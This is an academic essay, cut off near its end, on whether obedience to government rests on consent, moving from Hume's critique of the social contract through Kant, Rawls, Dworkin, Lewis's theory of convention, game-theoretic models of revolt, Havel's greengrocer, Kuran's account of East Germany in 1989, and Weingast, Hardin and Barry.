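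Hume concedes more to the Whigs. He argues that people are nearly equal in strength, so nobody could have subdued a multitude alone, and the earliest governments must have begun with some kind of consent. But even then people made no general promise to obey. A chieftain who had led them in war gave particular orders as the need arose, people found the orders useful, and obeying him gradually became a habit. Hume calls the result a "voluntary, and therefore precarious, acquiescence". He denies that governments still rest on consent, and holds that people can have obligations to them without it.

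### Conquest, usurpation and 1688

Hume argues that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, without even a pretence of fair consent. If a government were lawful only when its founders had obtained the people's consent, almost none would be. He assumes that many governments are lawful, and concludes that something else must make them so.

Hume doubts that elections show popular consent, because either a few great men decide for everyone or a crowd follows a ringleader whom hardly a dozen of them know. Even in Athens, once we count women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws had voted on them. Henry IV and Henry VII of England had no real title to the throne except election by parliament, yet neither would admit it, for fear of weakening his authority. Hume argues that their reluctance would be strange if consent were the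 only source of authority.

The Whigs' favourite example was the settlement of 1688 to 1689, in which parliament gave James II's throne to William and Mary. Hume replies that it changed only the succession to the crown, and that "the majority of seven hundred" decided it for nearly ten million people. He does not doubt that most of the ten million were content. But they had no choice in the matter, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit, so in the terms used here they acquiesced.

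Locke's principle of majority rule does not explain how the ten million had joined, because it binds only people who have already joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legitimacy uses the American philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the "originating consent" that sets up a government and the "joining consent" that later people give to it. History bears only on originating consent. A government that began in conquest might later win the consent of each of its subjects, and one that began with a contract would also need their consent, since Locke denied that a father's promise binds his son.

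Hume agrees that a government's origins do not settle whether it has a right to rule now. He remarks that if we traced any house or field back through its owners, we would find fraud or injustice somewhere, yet we do not usually conclude that the present owner has no title. His historical argument therefore refutes the view that a founding agreement still binds us, but it does not refute tacit consent, which he argues against separately.

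### The usurper whose followers wish his fall

Hume writes that a bold man at the head of an army or faction can often use violence and false pretences to take control of a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. He prevents open communication, so that his enemies cannot learn how many they are, and gives them no time to assemble. Even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall, but "their ignorance of each other's intention keeps them in awe", and Hume thinks this ignorance is the only thing that keeps the ruler safe.

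Suppose the usurper has a palace guard of a hundred men, any sixty of whom could depose him. All hundred want him gone, but each thinks that only ten or so of his comrades agree and that the rest would kill a mutineer. So each man salutes and sees ninety-nine others salute, which seems to confirm his fear. He correctly predicts what the others will do, but wrongly believes that most of them want the usurper to stay.

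The guards are a counterexample to Hume's 1741 claim that fear supports a government only if some people think it useful or entitled to rule. The guards may once have thought so, but they could all have stopped thinking it long ago and kept obeying.

This obedience rests entirely on mutual expectation and is very hard to call consent. No guard means to give the usurper a right, and each would help remove him if he knew that enough of the others would too. The two rowers in Hume's boat also act on what they expect of each other, but each is right about what the other wants. They could discuss the arrangement openly and go on rowing, whereas the usurper has to stop his guards from talking. Knowing that the others hate the usurper might not be enough to move a guard to act, since he also has to expect them to act, which Hume's word "intention" covers.

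Hume says that a new ruler's subjects usually obey him from fear and necessity. Over time, they come to regard the family they once considered usurpers as their lawful princes and obey from a sense of duty, though they still do not think they are choosing their ruler.

### Staying without agreeing

Hume's first argument against tacit consent rests on that last observation. A person can agree to something by staying only if he thinks he has a choice in the matter. People born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth, so their staying cannot be an agreement to obey.

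The first premise seems right. A traveller who opens her suitcase because she believes a customs officer is entitled to search it is recognising a right she thinks he already has, not giving him one. Similarly, Hume says subjects accept their prince because they think long possession has given him a title, and do not imagine that their acceptance gives him one.

The second premise is less secure. Hume attributes this belief to "all mankind", but makes an exception for places where people have carefully taught the doctrine of the contract. A convinced reader of Locke might stay in England and mean it as consent. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, thinks any state could deal with the difficulty by formally asking its citizens whether they accept membership, or by announcing that it will treat continued residence as approval.

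Asking people would work for those who said yes. It is less clear that the announcement would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority describes an example by the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, in which a window washer swings into a boardroom, proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. The directors' silence does not commit them to the date, because he has no standing to put the question. A government that does not yet have a right to rule may also lack the standing to decide what its residents' silence means.

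The same entry suggests that a resident of a reasonably just state may consent even if she never thinks about it. She knows the order she enjoys depends on general obedience, and that other people expect her to obey as they do, so perhaps they may treat her as having agreed. But they might count on her obedience without supposing that she has granted anybody a right, just as the usurper's guards expect obedience from one another. If she owes something to neighbours who bear burdens she would escape by disobeying, that is the duty of fairness that Simmons distinguished from consent.

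### The man carried aboard asleep

Hume argues that a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives on small daily wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compares saying that such a person consents to the government by staying to saying that a man freely consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though others carried him aboard while he slept and he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and dying.

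Some rulers have forbidden their subjects to leave. Under the emperor Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the old Muscovites forbade travel on pain of death. Hume thinks that a prince who stopped his subjects from emigrating in large numbers would be acting reasonably and would keep their allegiance, even though he had taken away the choice on which their supposed consent depended. A follower of Locke would reply that the prince had lost their allegiance. Hume's other example is harder to answer. He says that a foreigner who settles in a country, knowing its laws in advance, gives the truest tacit consent, yet governments rely less on his allegiance than on that of natives, who never made such a choice.

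Hume's ship example shows less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often agree to things because the alternative is terrible. They buy health insurance for fear of going without treatment, and soldiers who promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives are still supposed to keep the promise. Pomona College's class handout *Hume on Consent* (2024) compares the ship with a passage in the *Treatise* where Hume says that a dangerously wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon must do so. It is not obvious why the fear of death should cancel the passenger's consent if it does not cancel the patient's promise.

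The best answer is that the patient said he would pay, while the passenger has said nothing. The only sign of the passenger's consent is that he has not jumped overboard. He would have stayed aboard whether or not he accepted the captain's authority, so his staying is not evidence either way. On this reading, the difficulty of leaving makes silence uninformative, but it does not void every agreement that was hard to refuse. The argument then works against tacit consent by residence, at least for people who cannot easily move, but not against a poor immigrant's sworn oath of allegiance. The philosopher Stephen Puryear has since defended consent by residence against Hume's argument.

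The entry also suggests that the example may persuade us partly because someone forced the man aboard. Few people think that a state wrongs a child merely by governing the place where she is born. Suppose instead that the crew pull an unconscious swimmer out of the sea. He is aboard through nobody's fault, and he probably ought to follow the captain's reasonable safety orders even if he protests that he does not consent. This version supports Hume's conclusion better than his own does, because the swimmer seems to have a duty to obey that does not depend on his agreement.

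Hume remarks that if one human generation replaced another all at once, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the new generation might agree on a government of its own. But people are born and die every hour, and each grows up among others who already obey. A person who dislikes the established government but cannot leave can do little about it unless many others stop obeying it too.

Dietrich's remedy is for states to let their citizens emigrate, secede, or live without any state in an area set aside for the purpose. Suppose a socialist wants none of these options and cannot find anyone to found a socialist society with him. Dietrich says that he tacitly consents if he stays, because he has no right to other people's cooperation. This inference seems hasty, because the socialist has picked the least bad option open to him and may still regard the state as an imposition.

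### The usurper and the restored prince

Hume next imagines a usurper who banishes the lawful royal family and rules for ten or twelve years. His troops are so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even complains, though the people hate him. Then the native prince returns with an army raised abroad, and the people receive him with joy.

If living under a ruler counts as consent, the people consented to the usurper when they lived under him, just as they now consent to the prince. Hume assumes that only the prince had a right to their allegiance, so living under him cannot be what gave him that right.

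A consent theorist might reply that the people's joy is better evidence of consent than their residence. Hume answers that they welcome the prince because they believe he is already their lawful sovereign by birth. Someone who gladly returns a lost wallet to its owner does not make him the owner by returning it. Hume's answer depends on the people's belief, though, because if they welcomed a returning ruler because they wanted him, with no thought of his birth, their welcome would look much more like a choice.

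Another reply uses Simmons's point that consent may be necessary for an obligation without being sufficient. The people might have consented to both rulers, but the usurper's crime stopped their consent from binding them. This makes the theory consistent, but consent then does not distinguish the lawful ruler from the usurper.

Hume finds the same pattern of belief in the Britain of 1748, where some people were still loyal to the family of James II. Hardly anyone alive had been old enough to consent to that family's rule before parliament removed it, yet neither side treated personal consent as the issue. The family's opponents argued that it had lost its title when the nation justly expelled it. They did not argue that the loyalists could owe nothing to a king they had never promised to obey.

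### Whether a promise would add anything

Hume's last main argument is that consent would be superfluous even if people had given it. Some moral duties, he says, follow natural instincts. People love their children and pity the unfortunate without considering what society needs. Other duties run against instinct, and people accept them because they see that society would fall apart without them. He puts respecting property, keeping promises and allegiance to government in this second group.

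Hume draws the same conclusion from this as in the *Treatise*, that "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other". An opponent who says we must obey because we should keep our word has to explain why we should keep it. Hume thinks the opponent can only answer that society could not do without promises, and that the same appeal to society's needs would have justified obedience directly.

Hume's argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that promises bind for reasons other than the needs of society. In section 14 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that keeping faith belongs to people as people, not as members of society, so two men on a desert island must keep their bargains. A promise might also give another person a claim, so that breaking it wrongs her even if the general practice of promising does not suffer. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Authority of States* that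 consent can extend a government's authority only so far as consenting is valuable for its own sake, for example as a way for people to express their identification with their community. On any of these views, a promise to obey would add a reason to obey beyond the needs of society, and Hume's argument fails. His opponent must still show that people have made such a promise, which the arguments from belief and exit give us good reason to doubt.

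Chwaszcza (2013), in *Hume and the Social Contract*, draws out the related point that a contract could not create the duty to keep promises without circularity. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that every duty comes from agreement, but Locke did not think so. He can hold that people have a natural duty to keep promises but no natural duty to obey a government.

Someone can share Hume's view of promises and still think consent has a role in political obligation. The general usefulness of promising explains why patients should pay the surgeons they hire, but only a particular promise explains why this patient owes this surgeon ten pounds. Similarly, the needs of society might show that people ought to obey some government, and consent could determine which one. Hume recognizes that something must determine this, and he usually appeals to long possession. This gives him a substitute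 for consent, but it does not show that consent would be superfluous.

Dietrich objects to the other half of the argument, that the needs of society can by themselves oblige anyone to obey. He argues that people can have an interest in something without having an obligation. A contract might benefit a person greatly, but she would owe nothing under it until she signed. Chwaszcza describes Hume's position as rule-consequentialist, meaning that it justifies a rule by the good results of people generally following it. But this also requires the premise that people must follow a useful rule even when breaking it would do no harm, as with the shopkeeper's single tax bill. An anarchist would also deny that general obedience to states is useful.

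### If few people have ever consented

Hume says he does not mean to exclude consent as one just foundation of government. Where it exists, he calls it "surely the best and most sacred of any." This is surprising, given his view that consent adds nothing to the duty to obey. Perhaps he values it mainly as a safeguard. He writes that if people always understood their own interests, they would have submitted only to governments that every member had examined and agreed to. Their agreement would then be a good sign that the government served them, whether or not it was the source of their duty.

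But Hume argues that consent has very seldom existed, and so "some other foundation of government must also be admitted". Dietrich replies that this does not follow. Hume has shown that hardly any existing state meets the standard of consent, but the standard may still be correct, and perhaps most governments have no right to be obeyed. If inspectors found that nearly every factory in a town broke the safety code, we would not conclude that the code was wrong.

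Hume can resist this conclusion only if people generally do owe allegiance, and he supports that premise by appealing to general opinion. He says that what most people think proves little in astronomy, but that in morals "there is really no other standard" for settling a controversy. Most nations have believed that they were born to obey. Locke concluded from his theory that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government, and that a state may not tax people without their consent or their representatives'. Hume thinks these conclusions discredit the theory because they are so far from the practice of mankind. The only ancient text he knows that derives obedience from a promise is Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates uses the promise as a reason to stay in prison.

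If general opinion decides moral questions, as Hume argues, the contract theory could become true once enough people accept it, and his standard may soon have counted against him. Twenty-eight years after the essay, the American Declaration of Independence stated that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed.

Obedience also partly shapes general opinion about obedience. Hume himself says that subjection becomes so familiar that most people ask about its cause no more than they ask about the cause of gravity. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), thought this made such opinion a poor guide, because a long-lasting constitution, whatever its faults, gradually accustoms people to judge their rights by the existing state of things. If a usurper's descendants can make people believe they owe them obedience merely by staying in power,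 that belief is weak evidence of a duty to obey.

Still, Dietrich cannot dismiss the appeal to common conviction altogether, because he begins from the natural freedom of individuals, which he describes as a basic intuition that all liberal thinkers share. When convictions conflict, he and Hume disagree about which to keep. Hume is more certain that ordinary subjects owe allegiance than that nobody can acquire authority without consent, while Dietrich is more certain of the second claim.

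### Contracts that exist only in thought

Kant accepted that no original contract had ever taken place, but he kept the contract as "an idea of reason", which a legislator can use to test proposed laws. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. A law creating a hereditary ruling class fails this test. A heavy but proportional war tax passes even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. It would fail if the state taxed some estate owners and exempted others of the same class. The shopkeeper's tax would probably pass if every shop paid at the same rate, whatever she thought of the spending.

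The history of conquest is no objection to a contract of this kind. But Kant's test of a law has little to do with permission, since he says a law may be just even if the people would probably refuse it when asked. The people must also obey a law that fails the test. Kant thinks subjects must not resist even a ruler who has violated the contract, because a general practice of resistance would destroy the only condition in which people can have rights. He counts the British revolution among those that did great wrong. He notes that its leaders did not claim a right to depose James II, but invented the story that James had voluntarily abdicated.

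Rawls made the imaginary contract central to political philosophy again in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his version as a hypothetical agreement among free and equal persons on the basic terms of their cooperation. They choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions, so they cannot choose principles that favour themselves.

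The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 because you did not know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is worth much more. Nobody may make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. Or suppose that two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, and one says that the other would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. Dworkin thinks that this imagined agreement adds nothing to the claim that throwing in the hand is fair.

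He allows that hypothetical consent can matter when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion at that moment, a doctor who gives him one follows the man's actual wishes. But the shopkeeper is awake, so anyone can ask her whether she agrees to her tax.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts much of this. A stranger who weeds your garden unasked cannot demand $25 on the grounds that you would have agreed to pay it, and she thinks that only actual consent permits coercion. But she argues that hypothetical consent can still show that political principles are legitimate, by which she means justified. If people would choose certain principles under fair conditions, that may make the principles just, as a fair procedure makes its result fair whatever the result is. A separate theory must then explain who has to obey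 them. This is a reasonable defence of Rawls's method, but it means giving up the claim that hypothetical consent can bind the shopkeeper to her government.

David Estlund has tried to connect hypothetical consent more closely with the duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a plane crash, after which an attendant takes charge and can save many passengers if nearly everyone follows her instructions. One survivor refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that because refusing is wrong, the refusal is void, and the survivor has to obey as if he had consented. The entry replies that a void refusal may leave things as they were. The survivor had a duty to help rescue the others before he refused, and he still has it.

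## Obedience as an equilibrium, since 1969

Hume held that people can follow a convention without having promised anything, but he described conventions only briefly. David Lewis worked out the details in *Convention* (1969), using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Lewis was mainly interested in language. His teacher, W. V. Quine, had argued that conventions are agreements, and that people could not have agreed on the first words without already having words. Lewis answered that a convention needs no agreement, and said his theory was along Hume's lines. Other writers have since used similar ideas to explain why people obey governments.

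### What Lewis means by a convention

Two friends want to meet and hardly care where, so each tries to go wherever the other will go. If both go to the station, this is an equilibrium because neither would have done better by going somewhere else. Lewis calls it a coordination equilibrium because neither would have done better if the other had gone somewhere else, either. The same is true if both go to the café. Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which people's interests mostly coincide and there are at least two coordination equilibria where each person would do worse by being the only one to choose differently.

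Lewis revised his definition of convention several times. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, sets out the final version in full. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if it is common knowledge among them that, in nearly every case:

1. nearly all of them follow it;
2. nearly all of them expect nearly all the others to follow it;
3. they have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
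4. if nearly all follow it, nearly all want each remaining person to follow it too;
5. there is some other regularity, incompatible with the first, of which they would want the same if nearly all followed that one.

Driving on the right meets all five conditions, but breathing does not because it has no alternative. None of the conditions involves an agreement or a duty, or requires the regularity to be good.

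Conventions can start for trivial reasons. Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* describes an experiment in which people in groups of three each chose a red or a blue button and could not communicate. They played ten rounds and earned money only when all three chose the same colour. The red button was on the left, where people tend to look first, and 93 of the 141 participants chose it in the first round. Once people had coordinated on a colour, the great majority kept to it. Lewis explains such persistence by precedent. People expect others to do what worked last time, so they do it again, which gives everyone another reason to expect it next time.

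An agreement can also start a convention. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood until they agree that each will take a different direction. At first each man may feel bound by his promise. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything has replaced one of them. Each still takes his usual direction, because he knows he will have the ground to himself. Hume tells a similar story, in which allegiance outlives the promises that began it.

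Lewis even thinks that a fresh promise can prevent a regularity from being a convention. Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, quotes his example of people who solemnly swear to do something whatever happens. For a while, each might keep the oath even if everyone else broke it. Their behaviour would then not be a convention, because it would not depend on what they expected of one another. On this account, someone who obeys a government only because she swore to obey it is not following a convention. Many people may have both motives, but consent and convention are different explanations of obedience, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

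### The hunters who all catch rabbits

A convention can be worse for everyone than an alternative. Lewis borrows an example from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag together and eat well, or catch rabbits separately and eat badly. If even one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Hunters who trust one another to stay will therefore all hunt the stag. But if they have always caught rabbits separately, none of them gains by hunting a stag alone. Lewis accepts that catching rabbits is then a convention, although every hunter would eat better if they all hunted stag.

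According to Amadae, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a hunter might choose rabbits because they are safe, whatever he expects the others to do. This is partly right, since a rabbit hunter eats in any case. But if he were sure that all the others would hunt the stag, he would do better to join them, so his choice does depend on his expectations.

Another difficulty is that Lewis's final definition requires each hunter to want the others to keep catching rabbits, but he may not care if one of them wastes a day hunting a stag. Catching rabbits is still an equilibrium, and the argument about obedience requires only an equilibrium.

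A better equilibrium is harder to reach the more confident people must be in one another. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but who will keep whatever he receives if even one does not. All of them would gain if everyone paid, but Lewis would keep his own $10 because he is practically certain that someone will not pay. People can thus remain in a bad arrangement even though they all know of a better one and nobody is forcing them to stay.

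### Lewis on the social contract

In his third chapter Lewis argues that a convention is "different in principle" from the social contract of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. When people follow a convention, each prefers to conform if the others do. Under a social contract, each prefers general conformity to a state of nature in which nobody conforms. Someone with this second preference can still want to be the one exception, like a taxpayer who is glad that taxes exist but would rather not pay hers.

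Driving on one side of the road is a convention and, since the alternative is chaos, arguably a social contract too. Paying taxes is a social contract but not a convention if people would rather evade while others pay. Catching rabbits is a convention, at least on Lewis's first definition, but hardly a social contract, because the hunters do no better than they would without any arrangement. Obedience to a hated government can also be a convention without being a social contract, since each subject obeys because the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody obeyed. Showing that obedience is conventional therefore does not show that the subjects have anything like a contract.

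Lewis thinks many social contracts are also conventions, because a sense of obligation changes what people prefer. A taxpayer who would like to evade tax may think it unfair to do so while others pay. If we count this scruple among her preferences, she prefers to pay as long as the others do. Lewis mentions tacit consent and fair play as possible sources of such scruples. He does not need to decide whether anyone has consented, because the belief that one is bound can support a convention whether it is true or mistaken.

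He thinks the obligation arises from a person's preference for the status quo over the state of nature. Amadae objects that someone can like living in a civil society and still want to cheat when it suits her. The inference also seems too broad. Shopkeepers who pay protection money might prefer their gang to a war between several gangs, but this preference would not oblige them to pay.

Lewis also gives a more modest reason to follow conventions, which is that conforming usually suits both the person who conforms and the people who expect it of her. Guala points out that this reason comes from outside the convention. It rests partly on prudence and partly on a general principle against harming others. If nobody else benefits from a person's obedience, only the prudential part of the reason applies.

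### A revolt that all hundred subjects want

A small example shows how little obedience may tell us. A country has 100 subjects, and a revolt against its regime succeeds if at least 60 of them join. Each subject values the possible results as follows:

| | The revolt fails or never happens | The revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She obeys | 0 | 2 |
| She joins the revolt | −5 | 3 |

Universal obedience is an equilibrium, because a subject who revolts alone gets −5 instead of 0. Universal revolt is also an equilibrium, because a subject who stays at home while the other 99 revolt gets 2 instead of 3. No split between rebels and obedient subjects is stable, because rebels in a failed revolt would have done better to stay at home, and people who stayed out of a successful one would have done better to join. Everyone prefers universal revolt to universal obedience, because it gives each subject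 3 instead of 0.

Let *p* be the probability one subject assigns to at least 60 others joining. For simplicity, assume that otherwise 58 or fewer will, so her choice never decides the outcome. If she joins, she can expect 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is 8*p* − 5. If she stays out, she can expect 2*p*. Joining is better only if 8*p* − 5 is more than 2*p*, so *p* must exceed 5/6, or about 0.83.

If every subject puts *p* at 0.5, joining is worth −1 and staying out is worth 1, so all hundred obey. If every subject puts it at 0.9, joining is worth 2.2 and staying out is worth 1.8, so all hundred revolt. Their preferences are the same in both cases. A speech, a rumour or a large demonstration could raise *p* enough to cause the revolt without changing anyone's opinion of the regime.

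Now suppose the subjects like their regime, so that obeying it while it survives is worth 4 to each of them instead of 0. The other payoffs stay the same. Everyone now prefers universal obedience to universal revolt. If they put *p* at 0.5, all hundred obey, as they did when they hated the regime. Someone who saw only their behavior could not tell whether they liked the regime or hated it.

Even a revolt might not show that subjects disliked the regime. A subject who likes the regime can expect a payoff of 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) if she stays out, so joining is better for her only if *p* exceeds 0.9. She would then be so sure the regime will fall that she would join to be on the winning side. If everyone put *p* at 0.95, both countries would revolt, one of them against a regime that all its subjects liked. The two populations behave differently only if *p* lies between 5/6 and 0.9.

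Compliance shows that a subject would rather obey than disobey, given what she expects others to do and the consequences of disobeying. In this example, it rules out a subject who hates the regime so much that she would revolt alone. An observer who also knew her expectations could infer more. If she obeyed while putting *p* at 0.87, she would have to value the regime more highly than the subjects in the first country do. An observer can also infer more from obedience where people could refuse safely and without losing much. But without such information, compliance is not evidence of approval, because a subject who hates the regime and expects no one else to resist obeys, as does one who admires it.

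Compliance is poor evidence of consent because the subject, like the passenger in Hume's ship, would act as she does whether or not she accepted the regime's authority. Even if we learned that she approved of the regime, we would still not know that she had given it any right over her.

### The greengrocer's sign

The Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel described obedience of this kind in his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). The manager of a greengrocer's shop puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window, among the onions and carrots. Havel doubts that the manager has ever thought about what the slogan means. He displays it because headquarters sent it with the vegetables, because he has done so for years, because everyone else does, and because he could get into trouble if he refused.

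Havel thinks the sign really means that the greengrocer is obedient and wants to be left alone. If the authorities had ordered him to display the words "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", he would have been ashamed, even though the words would have been true. The official slogan lets him hide his fear behind what sounds like a conviction.

A woman who passes the shop probably doesn't read the sign, though she may have hung a similar one in her office an hour before. But signs like these are everywhere, and together they remind people what everyone does and what others expect of them. Each person who puts one up adds a little to the pressure on the rest. In the example of the revolt, this would keep *p* low.

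Havel concludes that the greengrocer is partly responsible for the system, since people like him keep it going. He does not have to believe the official lies, only to live as though he did. This is a harsh judgment on a man who could lose his job and harm his children's chances of higher education if he took down the sign. But even if Havel is right, helping to sustain a regime does not give it a right to rule. The greengrocer might be to blame for his compliance precisely because the regime has no such right.

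### East Germany in 1989

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe, he argued that this can make a regime look stable until shortly before it falls.

The subjects in the example above were all alike, but Kuran lets people differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they join it. In a society of ten, suppose one person protests whatever the others do. Two will join once 20 per cent of the population is protesting, and the next six will join at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent respectively. The tenth joins only if everyone else does, and even then would rather not. The first person's protest brings the total to only 10 per cent, so nobody else joins and the society looks calm.

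Then one of the two people who were waiting for 20 per cent has a bad experience at a government office and becomes willing to join at 10. She joins, which raises the total to 20 per cent, so the third person joins too. The fourth follows at 30 per cent, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person had been waiting for 30 per cent instead of 20, the protest would have stopped at two people. Neither an observer who saw one protester in each society nor the people living there could have known which society was close to revolution.

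Kuran uses this model to explain why the fall of East Germany's communist government surprised almost everyone. In Leipzig, weekly demonstrations grew through September and October 1989. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, the security forces did not fire on them, and the crowds kept growing. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kuran cites a survey by the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, which asked East Germans a few months afterwards whether, a year before the revolution, they had expected such a peaceful one. Only 5 per cent said they had. Another 18 per cent said yes, but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had come as a complete surprise.

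These figures are good evidence that East Germans had badly misjudged what one another would do. People usually overestimate their foresight once they know the outcome, so even more may have been surprised than said so. The figures are weaker evidence that most East Germans had secretly opposed the regime all along. Some may have turned against it only in 1989, and others may have been surprised chiefly that the revolution was peaceful. After the regime fell, people also had a reason to exaggerate how much they had disliked it.

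East Germany also differs from the revolt of the hundred subjects because the risk of protesting changed. The Soviet Union had become less willing to use its army to save its allies, and Hungary had opened its border to East Germans who wanted to leave. It would therefore be too strong to say that a change in expectations alone brought the government down. Still, a regime that had looked secure for decades collapsed within weeks, which would be hard to explain if its subjects had obeyed mainly because they approved of it.

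### Coordinating against a ruler

People's expectations of one another can also restrain a government. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast imagines a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If he violates the rights of either group and both resist, he fails and loses power, but if only one resists, he succeeds. A group that resists loses something whether or not it stops him. When the ruler attacks the first group, the second therefore has little immediate reason to help, so he may rule for a long time by mistreating one group while the other acquiesces.

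The two groups can protect themselves if each expects the other to resist whenever the ruler exceeds certain limits, so they need to agree on what those limits are. Weingast argues that a constitution can settle this by listing what a ruler may not do. When the ruler violates it, everyone then knows at the same time that they should act. If the ruler expects them to act, he respects the limits, and they may never have to resist.

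Weingast applies this to the English revolution of 1688. Charles II had acted against the Whigs with the support of many Tories. When James II attacked the Tories' interests too, the parties combined to remove him, and the settlement that followed set out limits both were prepared to defend. Hume had used the same settlement to show how few people had chosen the new monarch. The two accounts are compatible, since a settlement can restrain a king without the consent of ten million subjects.

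Weingast's theory explains how constitutional limits survive, but they can survive without being just. Two groups of landowners could agree to defend each other's property and leave their labourers with no rights. If the labourers could not organise, this arrangement might be as stable as one that protected them.

The political theorist Russell Hardin uses coordination to attack the idea of a social contract. In *Social Yes; Contract No*, Hardin (2014) points out that a third party, usually the state, enforces ordinary contracts, but no outside power enforces a constitution. He thinks contract theorists use the word "contract" very loosely so they can claim that citizens have consented and therefore have a moral obligation to defer to their government. He prefers Hume's term, acquiescence.

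Hardin calls founding a constitution "a massive act of coordination". If the constitution lasts for a while, people form habits and expectations around it that make any alternative hard to reach. A group that began to follow a different constitution would usually suffer for it even if nobody set out to punish them, just as someone would suffer for insisting on a currency that no shop accepted. A constitution can therefore bind people in practice without their agreement. Its long survival is also weak evidence that people like it, since they may keep it only because replacing it would be difficult.

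### Barry's objection

In *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, Barry (2010) argues that Hardin misreads Hume. Hardin took Hume to hold that large societies get their order from conventions that solve coordination problems. Barry replies that Hume's main conventions, such as respect for property, solve a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if none do. If Barry is right, expectations alone cannot keep people obedient, because someone who expects everyone else to respect property can still gain by stealing.

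The difference shows even in Hume's example of the rowers. Lewis treats their problem as finding a common rhythm, which neither man has reason to disturb. Barry thinks this adds something Hume did not need, since a convention exists as soon as the two men agree to row together.

Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) shows how the choice between the two readings depends on whether we count one-sided theft as a real option. Two people can each take the other's possessions or leave them alone. Each would seem to do best by taking the other's goods and keeping his own. If we rank the outcomes this way, they face a prisoner's dilemma. But Hume does not think one-sided theft would last, because the victim would soon start taking things too. If we exclude it, only mutual restraint and mutual theft remain, and each person will respect the other's property if he expects the same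 in return.

This defence of the coordination reading works for two neighbours, but not for the thief in a city of strangers. On Barry's reading, Hume accepts this and holds that once a society is no longer small, only a state can solve its prisoner's dilemmas. Barry traces this argument to Hobbes.

Punishment can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In an example Guala uses, two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each therefore does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If a penalty reduces the 3 to 0, each does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are both equilibria.

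The threat of a fine does the same for the shopkeeper's tax. The tax office makes a decisive difference to whether the shopkeeper pays, whereas Lewis had said that the highway patrol makes no important difference to which side of the road people use, since drivers would follow one another anyway.

Barry's objection therefore weakens one argument that people consent to conventional obedience. If obedience were like driving on the right, people might seem to obey willingly, since nobody would want to be the exception. But if it solves a prisoner's dilemma, many people would prefer to disobey while others obey, and they comply because the state will punish them if they don't. Their compliance is then even weaker evidence of consent.

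But the objection may also strengthen the case for the state's right to rule. People who only needed to coordinate might manage without a government, as speakers of a language do. People in a large-scale prisoner's dilemma may need a state to get something they all want but cannot get by trusting one another. That need still doesn't give the shopkeeper a reason to pay when she could safely evade.

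Barry's point holds for the shopkeeper, who would like to be the only one not paying, but much less well for the soldiers on whom punishment depends. Like the usurper's guards, a soldier who despises the regime does not want to be the only mutineer, but he would gladly join a mutiny he expected to succeed.

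## Simmons's conditions for tacit consent and the defence of consent by residence, 1976 to 2019

People can consent to things they dislike. A tenant who signs a lease at a rent she thinks outrageous still owes the rent. So some subjects might have consented to their government, even though obedience is poor evidence of what they want. To find out whether they did, we need to know what a person must do, or refrain from doing, to consent without words.

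Simmons gave an influential answer in a 1976 article, which he revised for his 1979 book. In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) credits him with persuading almost all political philosophers to abandon theories based on actual consent, but argues that Simmons's objections to consent by residence fail.

### Silence at a board meeting

Simmons distinguishes promising to do something oneself from consenting to what someone else does. When a man consents to a friend managing his money, for example, the friend gains a right to manage it and the man takes on a duty not to interfere. Simmons thinks people can consent only intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily.

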